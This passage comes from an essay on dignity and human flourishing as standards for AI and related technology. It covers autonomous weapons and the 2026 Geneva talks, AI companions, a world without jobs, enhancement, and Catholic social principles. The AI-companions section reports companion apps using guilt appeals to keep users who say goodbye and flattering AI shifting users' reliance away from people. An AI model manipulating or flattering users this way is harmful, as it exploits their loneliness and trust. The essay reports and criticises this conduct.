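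The Omega case had no obvious victim. From August 1994 the company Omega ran a "laserdrome" in Bonn, where players fired laser devices resembling sub-machine guns at sensors, some of them on other players' jackets. The Bonn police authority banned the version in which players fired at people and so were "playing at killing", with a fine of 10,000 marks per game, but did not ban firing at fixed sensors. Omega argued that the ban broke European rules on the freedom to provide services, because a British firm supplied the game and it was legal in the United Kingdom.

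The German judges accepted that the players were not degrading one another, according to the judgment that Christiane Trüe reprints in *Introduction to EU Law*. But they thought the game awakened or strengthened an attitude in players that denied other people's right to respect, and that nobody can waive dignity for entertainment. The European Court of Justice upheld the ban, as it announced in *Community law does not preclude the prohibition imposed in Germany* (2004). It reasoned that European law also protects dignity, that Germany did not have to show that other member states understood dignity in the same way, and that Bonn had gone no further than necessary because it banned only one version of the game.

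This ruling applies dignity very broadly. The police cited prevailing public values, not evidence that players became more callous, and the same reasoning could apply to paintball and many video games. The European judges may have been wise to let each country set its own level of protection, but as a result a game judged to offend human dignity in Bonn was lawful in Britain. This fits the legal scholar Christopher McCrudden's finding that courts in different countries agree on little more than a minimum core of the idea of dignity.

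### The dignity argument against autonomous weapons

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer, did much to bring dignity into the debate about "killer robots". In 2013, as the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, he defined them in his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This definition excludes most armed drones because, as Heyns explained in UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*, a human still decides whether to use lethal force.

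The Independent highlighted two of Heyns's objections: that there may be no adequate way to hold anyone legally accountable for what the robots do, and that robots should not have power of life and death over human beings. He asked governments for a moratorium while they considered the matter together. His later paper, *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (Heyns, 2017), distinguishes whether machines *can* choose targets as the law requires from whether they *should*. Dignity matters most for the second question, because that question arises even if the machines work perfectly.

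Leo XIV takes a similar position in paragraphs 197 to 200 of *Magnifica humanitas*, where he calls for traceable decisions, human control and an international framework. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) quotes his demand that lethal force remain under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". On a natural reading, each adjective excludes something. "Effective" rules out an officer approving targets faster than he can examine them. "Self-aware" rules out relying on a second machine to supervise the first, since Leo denies that AI systems have any experience or conscience. "Responsible" rules out cases where nobody has to answer for a mistake, so decisions must be traceable enough for investigators to find out who decided what, and on what information. His objection to "opaque" processes would also rule out a soldier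 acting on a recommendation he cannot understand.

The argument from dignity runs roughly like this:

1. Every human being, including an enemy soldier, has a worth that forbids treating him or her as a mere object.
2. Killing a person treats him as a mere object unless someone has deliberated about taking his life.
3. Only someone who can understand the value of a human life can deliberate in this sense.
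4. Machines cannot understand that value.
5. When an autonomous weapon selects and attacks a person, no human being has deliberated about taking that person's life.
6. So those who deploy the weapon treat the people it kills as mere objects.
7. No military advantage can justify treating people as mere objects.
8. Therefore the decision to kill must stay with human beings.

The premise about deliberation comes from Heyns, who told the UN Human Rights Council that taking any human life deserves at least some deliberation. For the premise about machines, JURIST's *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics* (2013) quotes his remark that they "lack morality and mortality". Human Rights Watch similarly argues that machines cannot understand or respect the value of a life because they are not living beings. Faster processors and better sensors do not refute this. But bullets do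 not understand the value of life either, and nobody requires them to, because the person who fires the gun can understand it. So the argument depends heavily on whether the people who deploy an autonomous weapon have deliberated enough.

A commander who sends an autonomous weapon to destroy the tanks in one valley during the next ten minutes has a fair idea of whom it will kill. If she releases it over a whole province for a month, she has almost no idea. Heyns therefore thought "meaningful human control" could help separate acceptable uses from unacceptable ones. This makes his view more plausible, but it replaces a ban on a kind of machine with a judgment about how specific a human decision has to be.

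Ordinary warfare doesn't meet a strict requirement that someone consider each victim before killing. Artillery crews fire at map coordinates, and a frightened sentry may shoot before he has thought at all. If their victims died as mere objects, much of war as people have always fought it violates human dignity. Otherwise, killing can respect dignity without anyone having considered the individual victim, and the objection to autonomous weapons is much weaker. Defenders of the objection can reply that some older weapons are wrong for the same reason. Most countries have joined the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, which kill whoever steps on them, though few defenders would also ban artillery.

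The aircraft ruling gives the argument less support than it may seem to. The German judges were protecting innocent people outside war, and they allowed the state to kill attackers. In war, a soldier may lawfully be targeted even while asleep. Heyns and his allies must explain why he has a complaint if a machine selects him but not if an enemy pilot bombs him. They can reply that the judges allowed force against attackers because it held them responsible for their choices, and that killing someone because his heat signature matches a pattern does not hold him responsible for anything. But killing him with a bomb dropped from 10,000 metres does not hold him responsible for anything either.

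### If the machine made fewer mistakes

Human soldiers kill civilians out of panic, hatred and revenge. Heyns acknowledged in his 2013 report that robots would not act from such motives and that they do not rape. If a machine also identified targets more accurately than soldiers do, more civilians would die under a ban.

In remarks published by the Global Campus of Human Rights, a speaker gave a hypothetical example in which people make targeting mistakes 40 per cent of the time and computers make them 10 per cent of the time. Over 100 attacks, that would be 40 mistakes against 10. The speaker worried about the computers' 10 mistakes because there might be nobody to hold accountable for them. But accountability is valuable partly because it prevents future deaths, and being able to put somebody on trial would hardly make up for the harm to the 30 extra victims of human error.

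Often a military can have both the machine's accuracy and a human decision. If the machine is more accurate because of its sensors and image recognition, an officer can use the same equipment to check a target and then decide for herself. The machine's accuracy may therefore be a reason to give officers better tools rather than to remove them. But an enemy may jam the radio link to the officer, missiles may arrive too fast for her to respond, or she may overrule the machine when it is right. In those cases, human control would lead to more deaths.

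The aircraft ruling does not resolve such cases. It forbids the state to kill some innocent people in order to rescue others, whereas here both methods of fighting kill innocent people by mistake and one kills fewer. The judges' principle that the state may protect people only by permissible means does not settle whether an autonomous weapon is a permissible means, which is the point in dispute. Someone who fully accepts the dignity argument has to accept the 30 extra deaths in order to keep machines from deciding whom to kill. Someone who finds that intolerable can still support human control while the machines are unreliable, but must be ready to change her mind if they improve.

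### What dignity adds to the law of war

Critics of the dignity argument against autonomous weapons doubt that it adds anything to existing objections. The law of war already requires armies to distinguish fighters from civilians, to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and to use no more force than is militarily necessary. In 2012, Human Rights Watch made a comprehensive case against autonomous weapons based on the risks to civilians and the machines' likely failure to follow these rules, as Sharkey (2018) recounts.

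The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, whose objection Sharkey discusses, argues that a family under bombardment is no better off if a human chose the target, because its terror and injuries are the same. He thinks people use "dignity" too loosely, and would invoke it only for serious violations of a few basic individual rights.

He is right about the injuries, but people can be wronged without feeling it. A judge who decides a verdict by tossing a coin wrongs the defendant even if the verdict is correct, because the defendant was entitled to her judgment. The comparison is weaker on a battlefield, since armies owe their enemies no hearing before they fire. It is much stronger in policing, where an officer normally has to consider whether a suspect could surrender or whether less force would do. Human Rights Watch doubts that autonomous weapons could judge when force is appropriate and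 how much to use. It also warns that such weapons could frighten people out of protesting. So dignity may add more to the case against armed police robots than to the case against autonomous anti-tank weapons, although diplomats have mostly discussed war.

Sharkey, a British computer scientist who opposes autonomous weapons, accepts that they can offend against dignity in several senses. But she argues that other weapons and technologies do too, and that the word itself is ambiguous. She advises opponents to argue from the law of war and the danger that such weapons will make wars more likely, as well as from dignity. This is sensible advice for campaigners. Dignity is the hardest of these objections to prove, but it is also the only one that would remain if the machines obeyed the law perfectly and did not make war more likely.

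In *Dignity, Ubuntu, Humanity and autonomous weapon systems (AWS) debate*, the legal scholar Thompson Chengeta answers critics who would exclude the idea of humanity from the discussion because it is vague. He connects it with *ubuntu*, an African idea of shared humanity that he traces to pre-colonial Zimbabwe, and points out that the idea of humanity has already shaped human rights law, the law of war and international criminal law. Treaties have referred to the "laws of humanity" since 1899, which shows that lawyers can work with an imprecise idea, though usually after governments have turned it into more specific rules.

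### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed such rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. The convention has five protocols on particular weapons, including one that banned blinding lasers in 1995. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

In October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair part of the convention's review conference, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028. That month, 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution on the subject, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

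The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Magnus Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording weakened. Most governments had supported negotiating a binding protocol, but by about 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November the draft committed them only to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30 a.m. the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

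The governments therefore agreed to begin developing rules, with a 2028 deadline, but did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding. Løvold blames the United States as well as Russia for weakening the text. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement", though she conceded that the Secretary-General had wanted a binding deal that year. In the same article, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

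Løvold, who writes for the advocacy group Lex International, considers it a failure, and the removal of "prohibitions and restrictions" supports his view. Activists cited by ABC News say armies have already used drones that can strike targets on their own, though only in a few places and not yet on a large scale. Løvold concludes that governments that want binding rules will have to seek them outside the convention, as supporters of the landmine ban did in 1997. Russia and the United States never joined that ban, and they would probably stay out of one on autonomous weapons too.

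## Human flourishing: rival definitions and three test cases

Dignity rules out certain ways of treating people, but it is little help in judging a product that degrades nobody, pleases its users and may still leave them worse off. For that, an official needs some idea of what it means to live well.

Philosophers discuss human flourishing in debates about well-being, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines as what is ultimately good for a person. They usually sort theories of well-being into three families. Hedonists hold that only pleasure and the absence of pain are good in themselves for people. Desire theorists hold that people do well when they get what they want. Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Accounts of flourishing are closest to the objective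 lists, but most also explain why an item belongs on the list, usually by saying that it fulfils human nature.

Income doesn't appear in any of these theories, because money is good only for what people can do with it. Economists use income as a stand-in for satisfied preferences, since richer people can usually get more of what they want. But if a man takes a better-paid job that injures his back, and spends the extra money on painkillers, his life is worse even though his income is higher.

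### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick devised a thought experiment that separates these theories. A machine stimulates your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank. You choose the experiences in advance, and once inside you believe they are real. Nozick asked whether you would plug in for life. He expected people to refuse, because they want to do things and be a certain kind of person, and the machine gives them only the experience of both. New Statesman (2025) quotes his remark that plugging in is "a kind of suicide".

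A hedonist has to say that the machine would make your life go better, as the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) points out. A desire theorist can agree with Nozick, since a woman who wants to write a novel does not get what she wants by hallucinating that she has written one. But if a man wants only to spend his life in the machine, the desire theorist has to say that his life there goes well, while an objective list theorist thinks he is missing almost everything that makes a life good.

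Most people refuse the machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 84 per cent of participants in one survey were averse to plugging in, and 71 per cent in another that used a shorter version of the story. They may refuse partly because they are attached to the life they already have. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, defends that explanation with a reversed case, in which people learn that their present life is the simulation and may unplug. When he tried this on students in 2010, about half chose to stay if he told them nothing about the life outside. When the philosopher Dan Weijers rewrote the story to remove this bias and other distractions, and asked people to choose for a stranger, aversion to the machine fell by 40 percentage points.

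So the refusals are weaker evidence against hedonism than Nozick supposed, but they are still some evidence. De Brigard's students had no reason to expect more pleasure outside, yet about half of them wanted to leave, which is odd if pleasure was all they cared about.

Objective lists have an awkward consequence too, since they seem to imply that something could be good for you even if it left you "utterly cold", as *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes. A woman might have friends, knowledge and good health and feel nothing about any of them. Aristotle answered that a good life is also pleasant to the person living it, because people with good characters enjoy acting well. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which proposes designing AI to support flourishing, similarly describes a cycle in which virtues help people reach worthwhile goals, and reaching them brings satisfaction and happiness. When this happens,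 as it often does, the choice of theory hardly matters, but it becomes important when technology supplies the satisfaction without the virtues or the achievement.

### Accounts of what people need in order to flourish

Aristotle reasoned that just as a good flute player plays well, a good human being does well whatever is characteristic of humans. He thought living by reason was characteristic of humans, and concluded that *eudaimonia* consists in using reason excellently, with courage, justice, generosity and the other virtues. He also held that people need some money, health, luck and, above all, friends. Anticipating Nozick, he said nobody would choose to keep a child's mind for life, however much he enjoyed childish pleasures. The argument is weakest in moving from what is characteristic of humans to what is good for them, since fraud is also characteristic of humans. Modern Aristotelians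 mostly rely on the more modest claim that people generally do badly without friendship, understanding and some control over their own conduct.

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, accepted most of this but thought Aristotle had described only an imperfect happiness. In the *Summa Theologiae* he considered wealth, honour, fame, power, health and pleasure, and argued that none of them could satisfy a person completely. He concluded that only seeing God after death could. This belief makes Catholics suspicious of anyone who promises complete fulfilment through technology, a suspicion nonbelievers can share without accepting Aquinas's view of God.

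The Australian legal philosopher John Finnis tried to keep the Catholic tradition's list of goods while relying less on claims about nature. *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980) names seven basic goods: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness (ordering one's own life intelligently) and religion, in a broad sense that includes asking whether the universe has an ultimate source. He thought people recognise these goods when they reflect on why they do anything. Someone who sincerely argues that knowledge is worthless is trying to get at the truth, and so treats knowledge as worth having. Finnis also denied that the goods can be measured on a common scale. On this view, an official can't justify sacrificing a few friendships by pointing to a large gain in knowledge, but a city also has little guidance on whether to spend its last million on a clinic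 or a library.

The capability approach starts from opportunities. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum listed ten things that every person should be able to have or do, up to a decent minimum:

- live a life of normal length;
- have good health, food and shelter;
- move about freely and be safe from violence;
- use the senses, imagination and thought, with an education that makes this possible;
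- love, grieve and feel other emotions without crippling fear;
- form and revise a plan of life;
- live with and for others, with self-respect and without humiliation;
- live with concern for animals and nature;
- laugh and play;
- control one's surroundings, by taking part in politics, owning property and seeking work on equal terms.

Sen and Nussbaum distinguish a capability from its exercise, which they call a functioning. Sen compares a person who fasts with one who starves. Both go without food, but only the person who fasts could eat. Nussbaum wants governments to give adults capabilities and let them decide whether to use them, though she makes an exception for children, who have to attend school. Sen never endorsed a fixed list of capabilities, because he thought each society should settle its priorities through public discussion.

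Shannon Vallor, an American philosopher of technology, worries more about character. In *Technology and the Virtues* (2016), she drew on Aristotle, Confucius and Buddhist thought to describe twelve "technomoral" virtues, including honesty, self-control, humility, empathy, care and civility. People acquire these virtues by practice, so she asks which habits a new device will exercise and which it will let weaken. People who settle every family argument about facts by checking a phone gain knowledge but may lose practice in disagreeing politely.

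Leo XIV discusses integral human development in paragraphs 82 to 85 of *Magnifica humanitas*. Paul VI had explained the idea in 1967 as a passage from less human to more human conditions. It begins with escape from hunger and oppression, continues through learning and culture to respect for other people's dignity and concern for the common good, and reaches its highest stage in faith. The lower stages overlap heavily with Nussbaum's list, but Paul VI described what people should become, while Nussbaum describes what they should be free to become. Her list requires only that people be able to worship, whereas Paul VI would say that the development of someone who can worship but never does is incomplete.

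### Whether governments may promote an idea of the good life

Many liberals think the government should not promote any particular idea of flourishing. Dworkin argued in 1978 that political decisions should be, as far as possible, independent of any particular view of the good life. Rawls later argued that free people who reason carefully will go on disagreeing about religion and how to live, and that because the state's power belongs to all of them, the state needs reasons for using it that all of them could accept. A minister who taxes video games because she considers reading nobler does not give gamers such a reason.

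Nussbaum replies that a government can secure capabilities without telling anyone to use them. For example, it can build a library and still let people spend their time on video games. She hopes that Catholics, Muslims and atheists can all support her list of capabilities for their own reasons, as they do with many constitutional rights.

The reply works well against the charge of coercion but less well against that of favouritism. Parents who believe that girls need no schooling will not find the list neutral, and a city with limited money that builds a library has less to spend on clinics. Nussbaum admits that her list has moral content but thinks it is thin enough to be fair. Joseph Raz, a liberal philosopher who rejected neutrality, went further in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argued that freedom is valuable when people have worthwhile things to choose between, so a government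 that cares about freedom can't be indifferent to which options exist.

The requirement of neutrality applies only to governments. A parent, a pope or a software designer may act on a view of the good life. A designer can hardly avoid doing so, because anyone who designs an app to reward an extra hour of chatting is acting on a view of how people should spend their evenings.

### AI companions

Companion apps offer an artificial friend, partner or mentor that is available at any hour and never loses patience. Many people use ordinary chatbots the same way. In a representative group of 2,028 British adults, 33 per cent had turned to AI for company or emotional support in the past year (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*).

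Most of the young adults in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of romantic relationships with AI companions, thought their relationships had improved their well-being. One preferred them to relationships with people because AI is "always positive". Another didn't know whether the companion had given the right answer or "just the answer I wanted to hear". A third participant found that his companion helped him with stress, and he stopped his medication and therapy.

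Leo XIV discusses relationships with AI companions in paragraph 100 of his letter. If he is right that AI systems experience nothing, a companion cannot care about its user. Aristotle thought that friends wish each other well and know that they do, so on his account the user would then have no friend, even if she feels better. Her situation is a mild version of the experience machine, except that she knows she is talking to an AI.

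The evidence on whether AI companions make people feel better is mixed. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) cites a 2024 study by De Freitas and colleagues in which AI companions relieved loneliness about as well as another person did, apparently because users felt heard. Longer trials have been less encouraging. Researchers at the University of British Columbia randomly assigned 296 first-term students to text another student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. According to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only the students who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that the improvement was around nine per cent. In *A Longitudinal Randomized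 Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 people either chat with the companion app Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day. After 21 days, they found no overall effect on social health or relationships.

To look for dependence, Kirk and colleagues altered the internal workings of an AI model so that they could adjust its friendliness, and randomly assigned 2,028 participants to versions ranging from cold to effusive. The participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people with warm versions felt sadder when conversations ended and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. The warmth did not measurably improve their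 emotional health or social connection.

About 23 per cent of participants came to like the AI less but mind its absence more, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependence. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, one extra person showed this pattern. The finding calls for some caution because participants' sadness rose mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose access, and because 45 per cent came to both like the AI more and miss it more, as people also do when they form ordinary attachments.

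Other studies measure whether AI takes the place of human company. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. The heaviest users ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for how lonely and sociable they had been at the start. But participants chose how long to chat, so some may have chatted more because they were having a bad month. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were more deeply engaged with chatbots at that point spent less time with people in person and had lower well-being, but this is also a correlation, and the influence may run both ways. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning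 to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, describes a year-long study in four countries in which loneliness seemed to lead people to use chatbots and chatbot use seemed to make them lonelier.

The best evidence of cause comes from taking AI away. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or two weeks, chosen at random. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by a tenth of a standard deviation, enough to move a person from the middle of a group of 100, ranked from least to most lonely, to about 46th place. They also saw more people in person, and some asked friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. The participants knew what they had given up, so some may have made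 a special effort to see friends. Most had used ChatGPT for practical tasks, so the result is not really about AI companions, but it suggests that even a useful assistant can displace small amounts of human contact.

Zhao and colleagues found no significant change in mood or broader psychological well-being. A strict hedonist would therefore see little benefit in those two weeks beyond the slight relief from loneliness, but an Aristotelian would see a clear benefit because people spent more of their time with others.

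The theories divide similarly over AI companions. Hedonists have no objection to a pleasant conversation with a machine, though Kirk's evidence suggests the pleasure wears off. Desire theorists defer to users who want a companion, unless the app creates that desire. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites an audit in which five of six major companion apps responded to a user's goodbye with tactics such as guilt appeals, which kept people talking. Nussbaum would ask whether the user can still form human ties if she wants to, so for her, studies of whether companions displace human relationships matter more than studies of mood. Vallor would look at users' habits, on which *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) offers some evidence. Its 1,364 participants either discussed personal matters with an AI for three weeks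 or had no AI to talk to. Those with a flattering AI became almost as inclined to seek its advice as that of friends and family, but the remaining gap was only 0.37 points smaller than with a neutral AI, on a seven-point scale.

For Aristotle, Finnis and Leo XIV, no trial could show that an AI companion is a friend. They could still accept it as a comfort, like a novel or a dog, as long as it didn't crowd out people. That condition matters most for someone who has nobody to crowd out. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, argue that a blanket ban on emotional language would take real support away from isolated users, and that labelling whole groups as vulnerable gives others an excuse to overrule them. They are right about a housebound widower whose children live abroad. But Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*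 (2026) reports lower well-being among people with few social contacts who sought emotional support from companions, so the people with the best reason to use them may also run the greatest risk. It would be easier to defend a ban on companions guilt-tripping users who say goodbye, since hardly any account of the good life would justify that.

### Ample income without jobs

If machines did almost all paid work and the government gave every adult a comfortable income, anyone who measures lives by income would see no loss. Leo XIV holds in paragraphs 148 to 156 of *Magnifica humanitas* that work is more than a source of income. John Paul II had argued in *Laborem exercens* (1981) that people develop themselves by working, so the effect on the worker matters more than the product.

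Research on unemployment supports part of this. In 1998 the economists Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann followed German men over several years and found that losing a job reduced their satisfaction with life by far more than the lost income could explain. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues report a field experiment in a refugee camp in Bangladesh that separated the effects of work and money. They randomly gave some of 745 Rohingya refugees paid work and others about the same amount of cash without work, and compared both groups with a third group that got neither. The work improved psychological well-being, but the cash alone did not. Two thirds of the workers were willing to carry on without pay.

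The refugees had little else to do, however, and people in richer places may suffer less from having no job than from lacking one when others work. They would have no need to feel ashamed if nobody had a job. Andrew Clark found in 2003 that unemployed people in Britain were less unhappy where more of their neighbours were also out of work. Clemens Hetschko and colleagues (2014) found that long-term unemployed Germans became much more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement, though little had changed except that they could call themselves retired instead of unemployed.

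Marie Jahoda and her colleagues found contrary evidence in the early 1930s, when they studied Marienthal, an Austrian village where the only large factory had closed and most families were out of work. Although they had more free time, the villagers borrowed fewer library books, dropped out of clubs and walked more slowly. Jahoda later concluded that a job gives people a timetable, company, a shared purpose, status and something to do. But the villagers were also poor and frightened, so Marienthal shows what happens when people lose both wages and work, which is not the case in dispute.

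Other activities can provide most of what Jahoda listed. A woman who runs a youth football club has a timetable, company and a purpose, and carers and monks have these things without an employer. But a job supplies them by default, while a volunteer has to organise them, and people who are already lonely or depressed are the least likely to manage that. A study of British workers by Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues (2019) found that about eight hours of paid work a week was enough to give people the mental health benefits of a job. So if there were too little work to go round, a government could share it out instead of abolishing it.

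The accounts of flourishing do not all support Leo here. Aristotle thought that people work in order to have leisure, and that wage labour left little room for virtue. He might have welcomed the machines, though he would have despised a life spent on entertainment. Hedonists may welcome them too, because Andreas Knabe and colleagues found in 2010 that unemployed Germans were less satisfied with their lives than employed ones but felt about as good over the course of a day. A desire theorist would let people decide, and would have to consider how many refugees chose to work for nothing. Nussbaum comes closest to Leo, since her list includes being able to seek work on equal terms. On her view, a society that pays everyone well but offers no jobs takes an option away even from people who would not have used it.

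### Enhancement and human limits

Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as weak memory, ageing and eventually death. In paragraphs 115 to 128 of his letter, Leo XIV defends human limits as a condition of love and growth. A father who sits up all night with a feverish child gives her something because his time and energy are limited. If they were unlimited, he would give up nothing by staying. Nussbaum made a similar argument without theology in her essay "Transcending Humanity" (1990). The Greek gods cannot die, so they have no occasion for courage, and their love affairs look frivolous next to those of mortals.

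The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known reply in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005). He separated dignity as moral status, which everyone has, from dignity as a quality, a kind of nobility that people have to different degrees. He argued that people with greatly enhanced abilities could have the same moral status as people today, and perhaps more of the quality. He also rejected the idea that a limit is good because it is natural, since cancer and dementia are natural too.

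The two sides are closer on moral status than they seem. On the Catholic account, a woman who takes a drug that doubles her memory keeps her full ontological dignity because she is still a human being. The two sides disagree about whether she would live better.

The defence of limits faces a serious objection. If people should keep their limits because they grow by facing them, it is hard to see why doctors should cure disease. In 1800 about four in ten children died before the age of five. Some of their parents no doubt grew in faith or tenderness through their grief, but hardly anyone thinks this was a reason to withhold vaccines.

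The Church runs thousands of hospitals, so it doesn't draw that conclusion. A defender of Leo can distinguish the general condition of being mortal and needing other people from the particular diseases that afflict them. A child cured of leukaemia is still mortal and still depends on others. This answers the objection, but the same can be said of most enhancements. A pill that added 20 healthy years would leave people mortal too. The argument from limits is therefore a strong objection to the ambition to abolish human vulnerability, though it is weak against almost any single step in that direction.

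Bostrom and Toby Ord made a related point in 2006 with their reversal test. Anyone who thinks that longer lives would make love shallower should ask whether shorter lives would make it deeper. If the answer is no, they should explain why the present length is right. Otherwise, they may simply be attached to what they know, like the people who refuse Nozick's machine. Leo's argument passes this test because it requires only that lives have some limit, not that 80 years is ideal.

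Hedonists and desire theorists side with Bostrom on most enhancements, provided they are safe and people want them. Aristotle would have had doubts about the more extreme ones. He observed that people do not wish their friends to become gods, because they would lose them as friends. Vallor worries that people who do not yet have the wisdom to use their present powers well are in no position to choose new ones.

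Suppose a company sells a widow a pill that ends her grief in an afternoon. A hedonist would recommend it, and a desire theorist would ask her what she wants. Nussbaum includes the ability to grieve in her ten capabilities, so she would object to anyone pressuring the widow to take the pill, but would let the widow decide. On Leo's view of limits, the widow's grief is part of having loved her husband, so the pill would take away more than pain.

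## The common good and subsidiarity: who should decide about AI

Dignity and flourishing are standards for judging what a technology does to people, but they don't determine who should own AI systems or set the rules for them. Catholic teachers answer those questions with five other principles, which Leo XIV sets out in paragraphs 59 to 80 of *Magnifica humanitas* and applies to AI in paragraphs 108 and 109.

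### The common good and total welfare

The common good is the set of social conditions that let people and groups reach their fulfilment, such as honest courts, clean air and schools open to everyone. Catholics hold that it is more than the sum of private benefits.

Suppose a city of 100,000 people wants an AI assistant to take over its permits, benefits and complaints. Under Policy A the assistant works only in the national language and on recent phones. Under Policy B the city spends part of the money on translation, a telephone line and a few staffed desks, so the assistant is slightly slower for everyone.

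| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Residents who gain | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| Hours each of them saves in a year | 10 | 9 |
| Total hours saved | 900,000 | 900,000 |
| Residents left without access or a say | 10,000 | 0 |

The policies are equal on these totals. An official who judges by total welfare may still prefer B, because an hour probably matters more to people who have little. If a charity compensated the 10,000 enough to make them as well off as they would have been under B, her objection would disappear. Someone who judges by the common good would still object, because these residents can't contest a bill or report a broken street light and so remain outside the public life of their own city.

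The common good rules out permanently excluding a group for other people's convenience, but it doesn't require equal gains. A council could defend Policy A for a year if it were using the savings to build Policy B. Every public service misses somebody, though, and the definition doesn't determine how much a city should spend to reach the last hundred people.

### Patents, algorithms and data

The universal destination of goods is the principle that the earth's goods are meant for everyone, so private property carries social duties. Thomas Aquinas thought people could own and manage things privately but should be ready to share them with those in need. Leo XIV extends the principle to patents, algorithms, platforms and data in paragraphs 65 to 67.

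The extension from land to algorithms is not obvious. Two farmers can't plough the same field at once, but millions of people can use the same algorithm, so excluding people from it protects only the owner's income. On the other hand, the earth existed before anyone owned it, whereas algorithms exist because somebody paid to make them.

The history of HIV drugs shows how patents can both encourage new medicines and keep them from patients. In 2000 a year's treatment cost more than $10,000, far more than most people with HIV in Africa could afford. In early 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered copies for $350 a year. Companies had developed the drugs partly because they expected patents to bring them a return, and without patents there might have been fewer drugs for Cipla to copy. Yet once the drugs existed, enforcing the patents everywhere would have left people to die when doctors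 could have saved them cheaply. On Leo's principle, a patent is legitimate while it helps to get medicines made and used, and the owner's claim weakens when the patent keeps medicines from people who will die without them. The same reasoning would apply to an AI model that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis.

Some developers accept part of this. The Decoder describes a policy paper in which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, compared access to AI with literacy and electricity and proposed a public fund to pay citizens a share of the proceeds from AI. But Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* quotes the company's view that taking part in the economy "should not depend on access to the most powerful models". Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil since 1982, but it gives them no say through the dividend in how the oil companies behave. An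 AI fund could likewise share the money while leaving control with the companies.

### Solidarity and social justice

Solidarity is a firm commitment to the good of all, grounded in people's dependence on one another. In 1987, John Paul II distinguished it from vague compassion for people far away. Time magazine reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour reading descriptions of violence and abuse so that OpenAI could train a filter. ChatGPT's users depended on those workers without meeting them. Solidarity would mean insisting on decent pay and psychological care for the workers, even if the product then cost more, rather than only feeling sorry for them.

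Social justice concerns how people arrange their institutions. Even if every clerk in the city is honest and kind, residents without a recent phone will lose out under Policy A because of how the council designed the service. Leo XIV's discussion of social justice in paragraphs 77 to 80 therefore applies to design and procurement as much as to the conduct of individual officials.

### Whether sharing and slowing down would hurt the poor

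Many defenders of free markets think these principles would harm the people they are supposed to help. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, offers a version of this view in *The Future is for Everyone*. He calls individual empowerment the source of prosperity and observes that more people shared in greater wealth, health and freedom after each great technological advance. He has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but there is some evidence for it. The share of people living in extreme poverty fell from about two in five in 1990 to fewer than one in ten in 2019, largely because of growth in countries such as China that had opened their markets.

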